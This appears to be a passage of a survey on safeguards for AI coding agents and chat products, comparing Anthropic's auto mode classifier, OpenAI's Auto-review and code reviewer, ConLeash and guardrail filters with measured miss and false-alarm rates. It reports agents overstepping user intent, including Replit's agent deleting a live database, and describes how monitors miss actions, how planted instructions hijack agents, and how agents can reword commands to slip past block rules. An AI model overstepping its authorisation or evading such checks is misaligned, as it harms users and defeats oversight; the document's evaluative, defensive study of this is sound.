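2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the developer can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
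3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. A fast filter answers yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter objects, the classifier examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the classifier still objects, the agent receives a refusal with a reason, and an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns the decision to the developer.

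Version control can restore only work that a developer has committed, so an edit in step 2 can still destroy uncommitted work without the classifier examining the edit.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page don't reach it directly. But the classifier also lacks some useful facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Detection got worse when Anthropic tried including the missing material. Anthropic also tried leaving out the user's messages, and that version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

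Anthropic has changed some of these steps since March. According to its documentation from late November, a refusal usually names the rule that the action broke, without a written explanation. The software also asks the user before the agent first reads a file outside the project, and the user can make the answer permanent. When there was no person to consult, the March version ended the run after repeated refusals, but the November version blocks the action and lets the agent continue.

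### The price of fewer false alarms

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter plus reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Blocks per 10,000 harmless actions | 850 | 40 |
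| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If 200 of an agent's harmless actions reach the classifier each day, the reasoning stage reduces false alarms from 17 a day to fewer than one. It also makes the limit of 20 refusals workable. False alarms would use up that limit after about 235 harmless actions with the filter alone, compared with about 5,000 with the full system. False alarms probably cluster, because a classifier that does not recognise a company's server will flag it repeatedly.

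The reasoning stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 21, but it also let through about two and a half times as many overeager actions. Anthropic chose this version, which people were more likely to leave on, over the stricter filter, which had better recall.

Most blocks may still be mistaken. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, only about one block in six would be correct. Users might soon ignore warnings that were wrong so often. But auto mode sends the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false alarm causes one retry and doesn't require anyone's attention.

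The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not authorised it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

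Even so, auto mode does much better than prompts under the formula from the first section. The software enforces each refusal, so close to 100% of correct warnings are acted on, although users can overrule some blocks. If auto mode ran in the same three-quarters of sessions that previously had prompts, it would stop about 62% of overeager actions (0.75 × 0.83), compared with an estimated 10% or so for prompts. The two estimates are based on different sets of dangerous actions, but the gap is so large that this probably does not explain all of it.

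### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Codex agent runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands within those limits, but it can't use the network. To do anything else, it must ask for permission. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent answers in the user's place after considering what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action.

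Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so it interrupted users three times instead of 720.

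Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that employees had approved in March. It refused the rest, about 90 per 10,000. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because people approve some dangerous requests. The refusal rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 40 per 10,000, because OpenAI counted only requests to leave the sandbox.

OpenAI measured misses using artificial cases, and Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overeager ones. Auto mode's corresponding figure is 83%, but it comes from real sessions, where the user's wishes may be harder to interpret, so the two results do not show which system is better.

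After release, OpenAI continued to track how often Codex asked to leave the sandbox, how much delay the review added, how often users overruled the review, and which commands it kept flagging. If users began overruling it more often, for instance, the designers could notice that users were losing patience before they switched the mode off.

### Adoption by choice and by default

By 30 April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most Codex Desktop use inside OpenAI, measured in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Counting tokens gives more weight to long sessions, which Auto-review suits best, so it could account for most tokens even if only a minority of employees used it. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many employees used the mode or whether they chose it themselves.

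Auto mode was optional at first. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) describes its release as a research preview in late March. Anthropic offered it on the Pro plan in May, and in June let people who use Claude through three other companies' cloud services opt in.

Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans on 14 August. Anthropic left existing settings in place but asked some users once whether they wanted to switch. It had already stopped charging customers on these plans for the extra tokens the classifier used. Auto mode stayed opt-in for longer for enterprise customers and those on other companies' clouds, so that administrators could review the change.

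That opt-in period has since ended. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode on only three plans on 26 August, but on every plan by 12 November. Sessions configured for American health-privacy law still start with manual prompts, as do runs that a program starts with no person present. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans.

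Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, writes that he chose auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting the consequences if it went wrong, whereas a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Heavy use from August onwards is therefore weak evidence that developers approve of auto mode. The shares who chose it earlier or switched back afterwards would be more informative, but Anthropic's August article gives neither. The programmer Simon Willison reports from a conversation with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode, but this is also weak evidence of approval because auto mode is the default there.

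*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, provides some evidence that users choose auto mode. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building his own version before auto mode existed. It used a small model to approve routine actions, about 90% of all actions, and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped it when auto mode arrived. Garner Health, by contrast, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic selected these customers, so their cases can illustrate why people adopt the mode but not how many do.

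Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the payroll company Gusto contained a refusal, and cites this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one refusal.

Relying on inertia is reasonable for a safeguard that only needs to stay on, and it probably protects many people who would never have changed a setting. But using auto mode as intended still requires some judgment, because Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes work themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on live cloud systems and checks each action himself. A user who got auto mode by default may not know when to do the same.

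Anthropic has continued to adjust when Claude Code asks for permission. On 6 November, it made auto mode stricter for some users who turn off usage reporting. If Anthropic's server can't check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses, instead of falling back on a built-in classifier. Three days later, Anthropic began letting extensions that Claude writes for Claude Code turn on in auto mode without a permission prompt.

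The company has also extended automated approval to finished code. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* describes a service, still in testing, that can approve routine code changes if a team's written policy allows it. Anthropic advised most customers to start in a mode where the service only observes.

### Are auto mode sessions safer in practice?

Among Anthropic's flagged sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 2.4% under auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, and a grade of 7 or more, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

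These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the article does not report how often each mode led to a flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which ended in serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the published figures would understate auto mode's advantage.

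Users also chose their own mode, which could have distorted the result. If many people, like Kunsman, return to manual review for work on live systems, manual sessions will include more work that could cause severe damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode sessions may also run longer and give the agent more opportunities to do harm, which could make auto mode look worse than it is.

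The grading may also be unreliable. The classifier typically errs by mistaking a vague request for permission, and the grading model had to make nearly the same judgment when it scored how explicitly the user had asked. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have left out some of the harmful actions that the classifier wrongly allowed. Anthropic does not report checking the grades against human judgments.

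The comparison therefore adds little to the planted-command experiment, in which the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people refused far fewer. An operator with many teams could get better evidence by randomly assigning some to each mode and counting serious incidents across all their sessions.

Auto mode could also lead agents to attempt more dangerous actions, because they do more work unattended. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and Zhou runs three or four sessions at once. If people miss about 86% of dangerous actions and the classifier misses 17%, auto mode would let more through in total only if agents attempted about five times as many. That is possible for someone who moves from supervised sessions to overnight runs, but much less likely for someone who had already turned the prompts off.

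### Why a probabilistic check is no guarantee

Critics object to relying on a model's judgment even when the model performs well on average. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) calls such judgments opaque, hard to audit and liable to vary, and argues that they should not be the only protection for safety-critical actions. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he notes that it missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. He would rather keep agents away from any data or tools they could use to do harm.

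Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Trębacz and colleagues likewise do not expect systems like Auto-review to provide firm guarantees, and they report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands. They also point out that Auto-review never examines actions inside the sandbox, and that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless.

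Both products let users write fixed rules to block actions that must never happen. Engineers at Nuro, for instance, forbid commands that delete whole folders. Such a rule is more dependable than telling the agent "don't push" in conversation, because the software may drop that message when it condenses a long session. But a rule blocks only commands that match its pattern, and an agent can sometimes get the same effect by writing the command in a form that doesn't match.

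In one attack test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. These results reflect the underlying models more than the two safeguards. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost none left for the classifier to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19.03% under Full Access to 5.83% under Auto-review. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that the test set was deliberately hostile and that these rates do not predict misses in ordinary work.

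A more basic objection is that a model has no access to what a user never wrote down. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* therefore argues that people must remain the final authority. It surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users set limits in advance, 15 asked for approval during the work and 14 let users write policies. It found none that used a second model to check actions against the user's intent. The paper treats this as large-scale evidence that human participation is more reliable.

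The survey was already out of date on this point, because Claude Code, one of the products surveyed, had offered auto mode since March, and auto mode does check actions against the user's messages. The argument about missing information is stronger, because Anthropic found consent errors of this kind in its own classifier. But that argument supports asking users when their wishes are unclear, which is much less work for them than approving every command.

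### Sandboxes, plans and scoped permissions

A sandbox can prevent some harm without judging anybody's intentions. If the agent has no network access, it can't send a password to another server, however convincing a planted instruction may be. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Developers who tire of this may widen the limits or remove them. In July 2025, the coding product Replit's agent deleted a live database, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security* attributes this to a sandbox that gave the agent too much access. The paper found only two products that supported narrowing permissions at all after users had widened them.

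A sandbox also does not protect anything the agent must be able to change, such as the project's own files, so it works best alongside a reviewer. With the sandbox in place, only 7.2% of actions in OpenAI's snapshot went to Auto-review. Claude Code users can also combine auto mode with a sandbox, but they have to set up the sandbox.

Plan approval lets the user make one decision before the work begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes but normally can't edit the project until the user accepts the plan. The user can then let auto mode handle the individual actions or approve each edit by hand. Users reject plans far more often than they reject commands, so their review is most likely to be useful at the planning stage. However, a plan to "update the billing module" may not mention the command that later damages it, so a person or an automated system still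 has to check the actions. Some users will find even one approval too many, as Vonk did when he gave up plan mode for auto mode.

ConLeash, a research system built by Li and colleagues, keeps permission prompts but applies each answer to a defined range of later actions. If a user lets the agent search one project folder, the agent can search there again without asking, but it must ask before searching the user's home folder. The system describes each action by its input scope, its effects, the destination of its output and the sensitivity of the data. It allows an action without asking if the user has already granted a permission that is at least as broad on all four. Users can also state prohibitions in ordinary language, and these override any permission.

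Li and colleagues had 16 participants try both ConLeash and ordinary prompts offering "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow". Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash's lasting permissions all had limits, whereas "Always Allow" covered every use of a tool. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. All 16 said they would trust ConLeash over an automated approver if the two disagreed.

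The study was small and short, and the system's designers ran it. Its main result shows that people will use narrower permissions when the prompt makes them easy to choose, but it does not show that they will refuse a dangerous request later. The participants' stated preference for caution also deserves some scepticism, since 13 of the 16 had said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

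In a separate test, Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 actions. They judged that 291 of these actions went beyond what the user had previously authorised. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291, and auto mode detected six. As the researchers acknowledge, auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and many of the 291 were probably harmless, such as writing to a second project. But auto mode also approved deleting a folder in a project that the user had not authorised the agent to touch.

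ConLeash is also not fully deterministic, despite its fixed rules, because a language model first has to translate each action into the four properties. This translation takes 4.69 seconds, and inconsistent translations caused some unnecessary prompts. If every crossing ConLeash detected in the replayed sessions had produced a prompt, developers would have faced about one for every five actions. Widening permissions during a session would reduce that rate, but it would have to fall a long way to approach the three interruptions per 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot.

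## OpenAI's automated code reviewer

Auto mode and Auto-review check what an agent does on a developer's machine, but not whether the code it writes is correct. An agent with permission to edit a billing module can still introduce a bug that charges customers twice. Software teams have long used code review to catch such bugs, with a colleague reading each pull request (a proposed set of code changes) before it becomes part of the product. Agents now produce more code than colleagues have time to read, so some companies also have AI models review it.

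OpenAI added an automated code reviewer to Codex in September 2025. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it. They accepted a modest loss of recall so that developers would trust the comments and keep reading them.

### What it checks and where it appears

According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer compares the stated purpose of a pull request with what the changes do. It also reads the rest of the project and runs code and tests. Teams can turn it on for projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. It then reviews each pull request when the author marks the request as ready. Developers can also request a review by writing "@codex review", and can ask Codex in the same discussion to make the suggested fix. They can also run the reviewer on their own machines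 before a colleague sees the code.

In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) explains that developers already use and trust code review, so they don't have to learn a new safety routine to use the tool. The drawback is that they have firm expectations about how many comments should be worth reading.

### When a comment is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because people find them impractical, and that users will bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome". They offer no data for this, though it fits the research on ignored warnings. They express the trade-off as a formula for the expected value of showing a comment:

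value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. The developer has to spend effort checking the comment either way.

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes, a correct comment saves 30, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that is 80% likely to be right saves 0.8 × 30 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 17 minutes on average. For one that is 30% likely to be right, the result is 0.3 × 30 − 5 − 0.7 × 10 = −3 minutes, so the reviewer should not post it. The break-even probability is 37.5% in this example, but it depends heavily on how much harm the fault would do.

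| Comment (invented figures) | Chance it is right | Minutes saved if right | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bug | 80% | 30 | +17 |
| Doubtful bug | 30% | 30 | −3 |
| Doubtful bug that could stop a product launch | 30% | 600 | +168 |
| Certain spelling mistake | 100% | 2 | −3 |

The last row resembles an example from Trębacz and colleagues, who doubt that a typo in a personal research notebook is worth pointing out, even when the reviewer is right.

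In the second row, hiding ten such comments saves developers a net 30 minutes but leaves three faults in the code, because three of the comments were correct.

The time lost to a false alarm is the hardest term to estimate, because false alarms also affect how developers read later comments. If one false alarm makes a developer skim the next correct comment, the total loss might be 30 minutes instead of 10, and the break-even point would rise to 58%. A reviewer that weighed only developers' time would post too few comments about faults that mainly hurt customers.

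Teams can adjust how much the reviewer reports by adding a file of instructions to their project. The instructions can limit it to the most certain and critical faults, have it report as many as possible, or set a level in between.

OpenAI also uses automated checks to score the code that models write during training, and the models learn to write code that scores well. No developer has to read each verdict, so Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from this checker than from the reviewer used on real pull requests, in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. The training checker can also use extra information about the task, whereas the pull request reviewer often has to infer what the author wanted.

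OpenAI trains its code reviewer as a separate task because it thinks that using one checker both to train coding models and to review code could fail at both. A coding model that learned to satisfy an over-sensitive checker might write cautious, stylised code that annoys its users.

### Access to the whole project

OpenAI had earlier trained "critic" models, known as CriticGPT, to describe problems in code written by a model (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer that did not exist.

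Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff, perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is the fastest method, but it leaves out information the reviewer may need. For instance, if a changed line calls a function defined in another file, the diff may not show whether that function can return an empty value, so the reviewer has to guess whether to post a warning.

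OpenAI compared the methods by having experienced software engineers judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Better information therefore improved both precision and recall, which a stricter threshold for posting comments could not have done. Training a version of the model specifically for review further reduced the share of wrong or unimportant comments.

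The engineers' judgments are uncertain. Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers struggle to tell whether a comment is correct when they don't maintain the code. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found that Codex was right only after about an hour of investigation. A developer who gave up after five minutes would have dismissed a correct warning. If checking took an hour instead of five minutes, the 80% comment in the example would be worth −38 minutes.

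### The earlier case of Facebook's Infer

Facebook's engineers had learned years earlier that developers can still ignore an accurate checker. Their tool, Infer, performs static analysis, looking for faults in code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the engineers at first ran Infer every night on the company's whole Android codebase, examined the results by hand, and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The engineers believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were wrong, yet developers fixed almost none of the issues.

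The engineers then ran Infer on each code change when its author submitted it for review, and posted the results as review comments. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its share of wrong reports had not changed. Facebook reported a fix rate of around 80% when it released Infer as open-source software.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons. The first was that a report about old code interrupted their work and made them recall a different problem, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code. The second was that a report on a new change usually reached the person who had caused the fault, while the nightly list could assign a fault to someone who had never worked on that code.

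The nightly trial involved few issues, but chance can't plausibly explain a rise from almost zero to 70%. But part of the rise may come from the kind of fault reported. The nightly runs covered the whole codebase, including old code that may have worked well enough for years, while the review comments usually covered only new problems. Developers had more reason to fix a fault they were about to release.

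Developers did not fix the bugs in Infer's nightly reports despite the tool's high precision, so precision alone is not enough. OpenAI's reviewer was both highly precise and part of code review from the start, so its results can't show how much each factor contributed.

Facebook also found a way to tolerate more false alarms where the stakes were high. Zoncolan, its tool for finding security faults, could send warnings about a new code change to an on-call security engineer, who decided whether to comment. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs. Having a specialist screen the warnings lets a company catch more real bugs without asking every developer to read the false alarms, but the company has to pay for the specialist.

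### OpenAI's results in late 2025

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, as well as every pull request inside it. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and that over 80% of reactions to them were positive.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure how developers responded to comments, not how many faults were prevented. Developers made no code change after 47.3% of comments, which may have been wrong, trivial, or correct but ignored. The figure therefore doesn't show how often developers acted on correct comments. Assuming they acted only on correct ones, they acted on about 66% of those if 80% of all comments were correct, and about 88% if 60% were.

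A code change made after a review comment doesn't prove that the fault is gone. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a program that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. The programmer adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still lets zero through. A later revision fixes this too, but then a change elsewhere brings the fault back. A count of comments that led to code changes would include the first, partial repair as a success. Programmers also often made their changes with Codex's help, so accepting a comment could take less effort than working out whether it was right.

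The 80% figure covers only comments that drew a reaction, and Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many did. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) found that Google developers gave explicit feedback on about 10% of an AI reviewer's comments, while an estimated 40% of the comments led to a fix. If OpenAI's developers reacted as rarely, about 8% of comments would have drawn a positive reaction.

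Trębacz and colleagues also compared reviews of code written by Codex with reviews of code written by people. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. If the 46%, the 53% and the overall 52.7% describe the same set of comments, then only about 4% of the comments (at most about 11%, allowing for rounding) concerned code written entirely by Codex, and the overall rate almost entirely reflects reviews of human work.

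The researchers regard 46% and 53% as similar, and take this as a sign that the reviewer still works on agents' code. But the same underlying model writes and reviews that code, so it may overlook its own mistakes. A fault that it misses both times produces no comment, so the rate of code changes can't reveal it. In a separate test on known faults, the reviewer found a larger share of the faults in human-written code than in model-written code. Its detection rate also fell faster on model-written code when the researchers gave it less computation.

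Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer prevented launch-blocking problems and several critical failures, but they don't count or describe these cases. They have also seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed bug fixes. This could show that the reviewer improves safety, but they give no numbers or comparison group. The models that write the code were also improving, and that alone could have reduced the number of fixes.

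### How often developers act on AI comments elsewhere

Three independent studies measured how developers responded to AI reviewers on GitHub. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined simple review tools that projects could add to their automated workflows. It used AI models to judge whether later code changes addressed each comment, and compared the results with those for human comments from the same projects and period. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects that used newer reviewers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used 54,713 comments from three products to measure how often people marked the discussion of an AI comment as resolved.

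| Study | What counted as acting on a comment | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes addressed it at least partly | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Zhong and colleagues | A related change followed without further discussion (human-written code) | 24.5% | 47.6% |
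| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% | Not measured |

Different definitions explain much of the spread. Marking a discussion as resolved takes one click and requires no change to the code, but developers sometimes forget to do it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment. The 54.8% for Codex is close to OpenAI's 52.7% but doesn't confirm that figure, because OpenAI counted code changes.

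The lowest rates come from old tools. Many of the tools Sun and colleagues studied used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the most popular one attached a general comment to each file. About 40% of that tool's comments contained no specific suggestion. Rates were higher for tools that commented on particular lines, and for short comments, comments with example code, and reviews that a developer had requested. The study found no comments from the tool in 37.1% of the established projects that had installed one.

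Newer AI reviewers still lag well behind people on both of Zhong and colleagues' measures. Some of the gap may be social, because a human reviewer can refuse to approve the change and will notice being ignored. AI reviewers also made far more code suggestions in this sample, 88,011 compared with 25,673 from people, so a low adoption rate can still mean many improvements.

Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment was still useful. Most of the rest were matters of preference, were put off until later, or concerned faults that developers said they had fixed without any visible change. Because the sample includes only suggestions that developers answered, it can't show why they leave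 others unanswered, and at least 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment.

In the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, developers most often rejected comments because the code was written that way on purpose (112 cases). They rejected another 67 as incorrect. A reviewer can read every file in a project and still miss a decision that the team never wrote down.

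### Missed faults and clean reviews

These response rates don't count faults that the reviewer missed. Benchmarks can estimate how many faults are missed, because their designers know about some of the faults in advance. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested several tools, including Codex, and found that they identified only about 40% of the issues human reviewers had raised. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest systems detected about a third of known defects.

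A third benchmark, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), reported much better results. Its best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs people found before merging the code and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. The three benchmarks use different faults and models, so no single recall figure applies to all AI review. They also include only faults that somebody eventually discovered.

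The drop from 79.6% to 64.2% suggests that bugs human reviewers miss are also somewhat harder for AI to find. The agent still found most of them, so it could add a good deal to human review if people kept reviewing carefully.

Trębacz says people at OpenAI have already begun to rely on the reviewer and may assume code is safe to release once the reviewer approves it. She doesn't consider the problem prominent yet, and the company monitors how many faults still get through. OpenAI advises customers to keep their human reviewers and use Codex as an additional one.

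An invented example shows how much this advice matters. Suppose 20 of 100 pull requests contain a serious fault, the AI reviewer catches half of these faults, and human reviewers catch 40%, independently of the AI. Authors fix every fault that either reports.

| Serious faults that get through, out of 20 | Humans catch 40% | Humans catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Human review only | 12 | 8 |
| AI review, then careful human review | 6 | 4 |
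| AI review, with humans skipping code that gets no comments | 10 | 10 |

If people stop checking code that the AI reviewer passes, most of the benefit in the first column disappears. In the second column, where people were better than the AI at finding faults, the team releases more faults than before it adopted the tool. High precision may make people more likely to stop checking, because developers who find the reviewer's comments reliable may also trust it when it posts none.

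Project teams on GitHub show little sign so far of treating AI review as sufficient. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests, mostly from projects where coding agents contribute, and found that teams merged 45.2% of those with only AI review, compared with 68.4% of those with only human review. People may not bother to review pull requests they never intend to accept, so the gap doesn't show that AI review made the code worse.

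## Filters, model switching and parental controls in chat products

In chat products, the people who decide whether a safeguard runs are often not the ones who deal with its drawbacks. Users can't ignore a filter that blocks their question the way a developer can ignore a code reviewer's comment. A business chooses a filter, which sometimes blocks its customers' harmless requests. OpenAI decided to move ChatGPT users to a different model during sensitive conversations, and some of those users protested. Parents decide whether to use parental controls, which restrict their teenagers.

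### How a filter works and what it blocks

A filter is a classifier that is separate from the chatbot. An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the chatbot, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Many filters score how likely each text is to be harmful, and the software blocks anything that scores above a set threshold.

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured how such a filter changes what users receive. They placed Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of a written answer, in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. They tested the pair on 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming. In one setup, the filter blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. In another, it blocked only the highest-scoring prompts outright and checked the model's answers to the doubtful ones.

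| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered, out of 720 | Harmless prompts refused, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 |
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 17 | 27 |
| Input filter, threshold 0.765 | about 33 | 10 |
| Input filter plus a check of doubtful answers | 40 | 10 |

At its original threshold, the filter blocked nearly all the harmful prompts but also about one in nine harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 0.765 let through 17 more harmless prompts and about 16 more harmful ones. This change did slightly better than the more complex setup with answer checks. Six of the 13 answers that the second check blocked were safe, according to a manual review.

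A business would probably see a much smaller share of its own customers' requests refused than in this test. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark that researchers built to provoke unnecessary refusals, and ordinary customers ask few questions of this kind. For example, both filtered arrangements blocked a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo.

The filter may also protect less than these results suggest. The researchers counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, but six of the 40 unfiltered answers they read were safe. A larger commercial model would probably refuse more harmful prompts by itself, leaving fewer for the filter to stop. The filter's miss rate also varied between sets of harmful prompts. With the threshold at 0.5, it missed 2 of 520 prompts in one set and 15 of 200 in another.

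A business can tune the filter's threshold on a sample of its own traffic, but it may still get more false alarms than it planned for. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned the filter to refuse at most 10% of the harmless prompts in one part of their data, it refused 14% of the harmless prompts in the rest. The test had few harmless prompts, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

### Delay

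Filters also make users wait while the check runs. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) measured average delays from about 0.04 seconds for a small dedicated classifier to 8.9 seconds for a general-purpose model that reasoned before deciding. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells filters, and the fastest filters in their test were the company's own. The models tested are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

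The extra time did not always improve results much. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned step by step instead of answering at once, its average delay on attack prompts rose from 2.2 to 8.6 seconds. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed on four of the five sets of attacks. On the fifth, which had very long prompts, it rose from 0.55 to 0.77.

The same tests show that a single score can be misleading when a business is choosing a filter. Microsoft's Azure filter scored a perfect 1.0 on one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but it avoided false alarms by blocking almost nothing, and it scored 0.01 on one set of attacks. Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 0.92 on those attacks but only 0.11 on a public collection of popular ChatGPT prompts, which implies that it blocked most of them.

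### How Uber chose a filter

Uber's engineers have described how they chose between these drawbacks, a business decision that benchmarks can't predict. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company screens requests to its customer-facing AI agents and the agents' replies. Each check had to take less than 100 milliseconds in at least 90% of cases. Models that Uber reached through OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers couldn't meet this limit consistently, so the engineers compared five models that they could run themselves.

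| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
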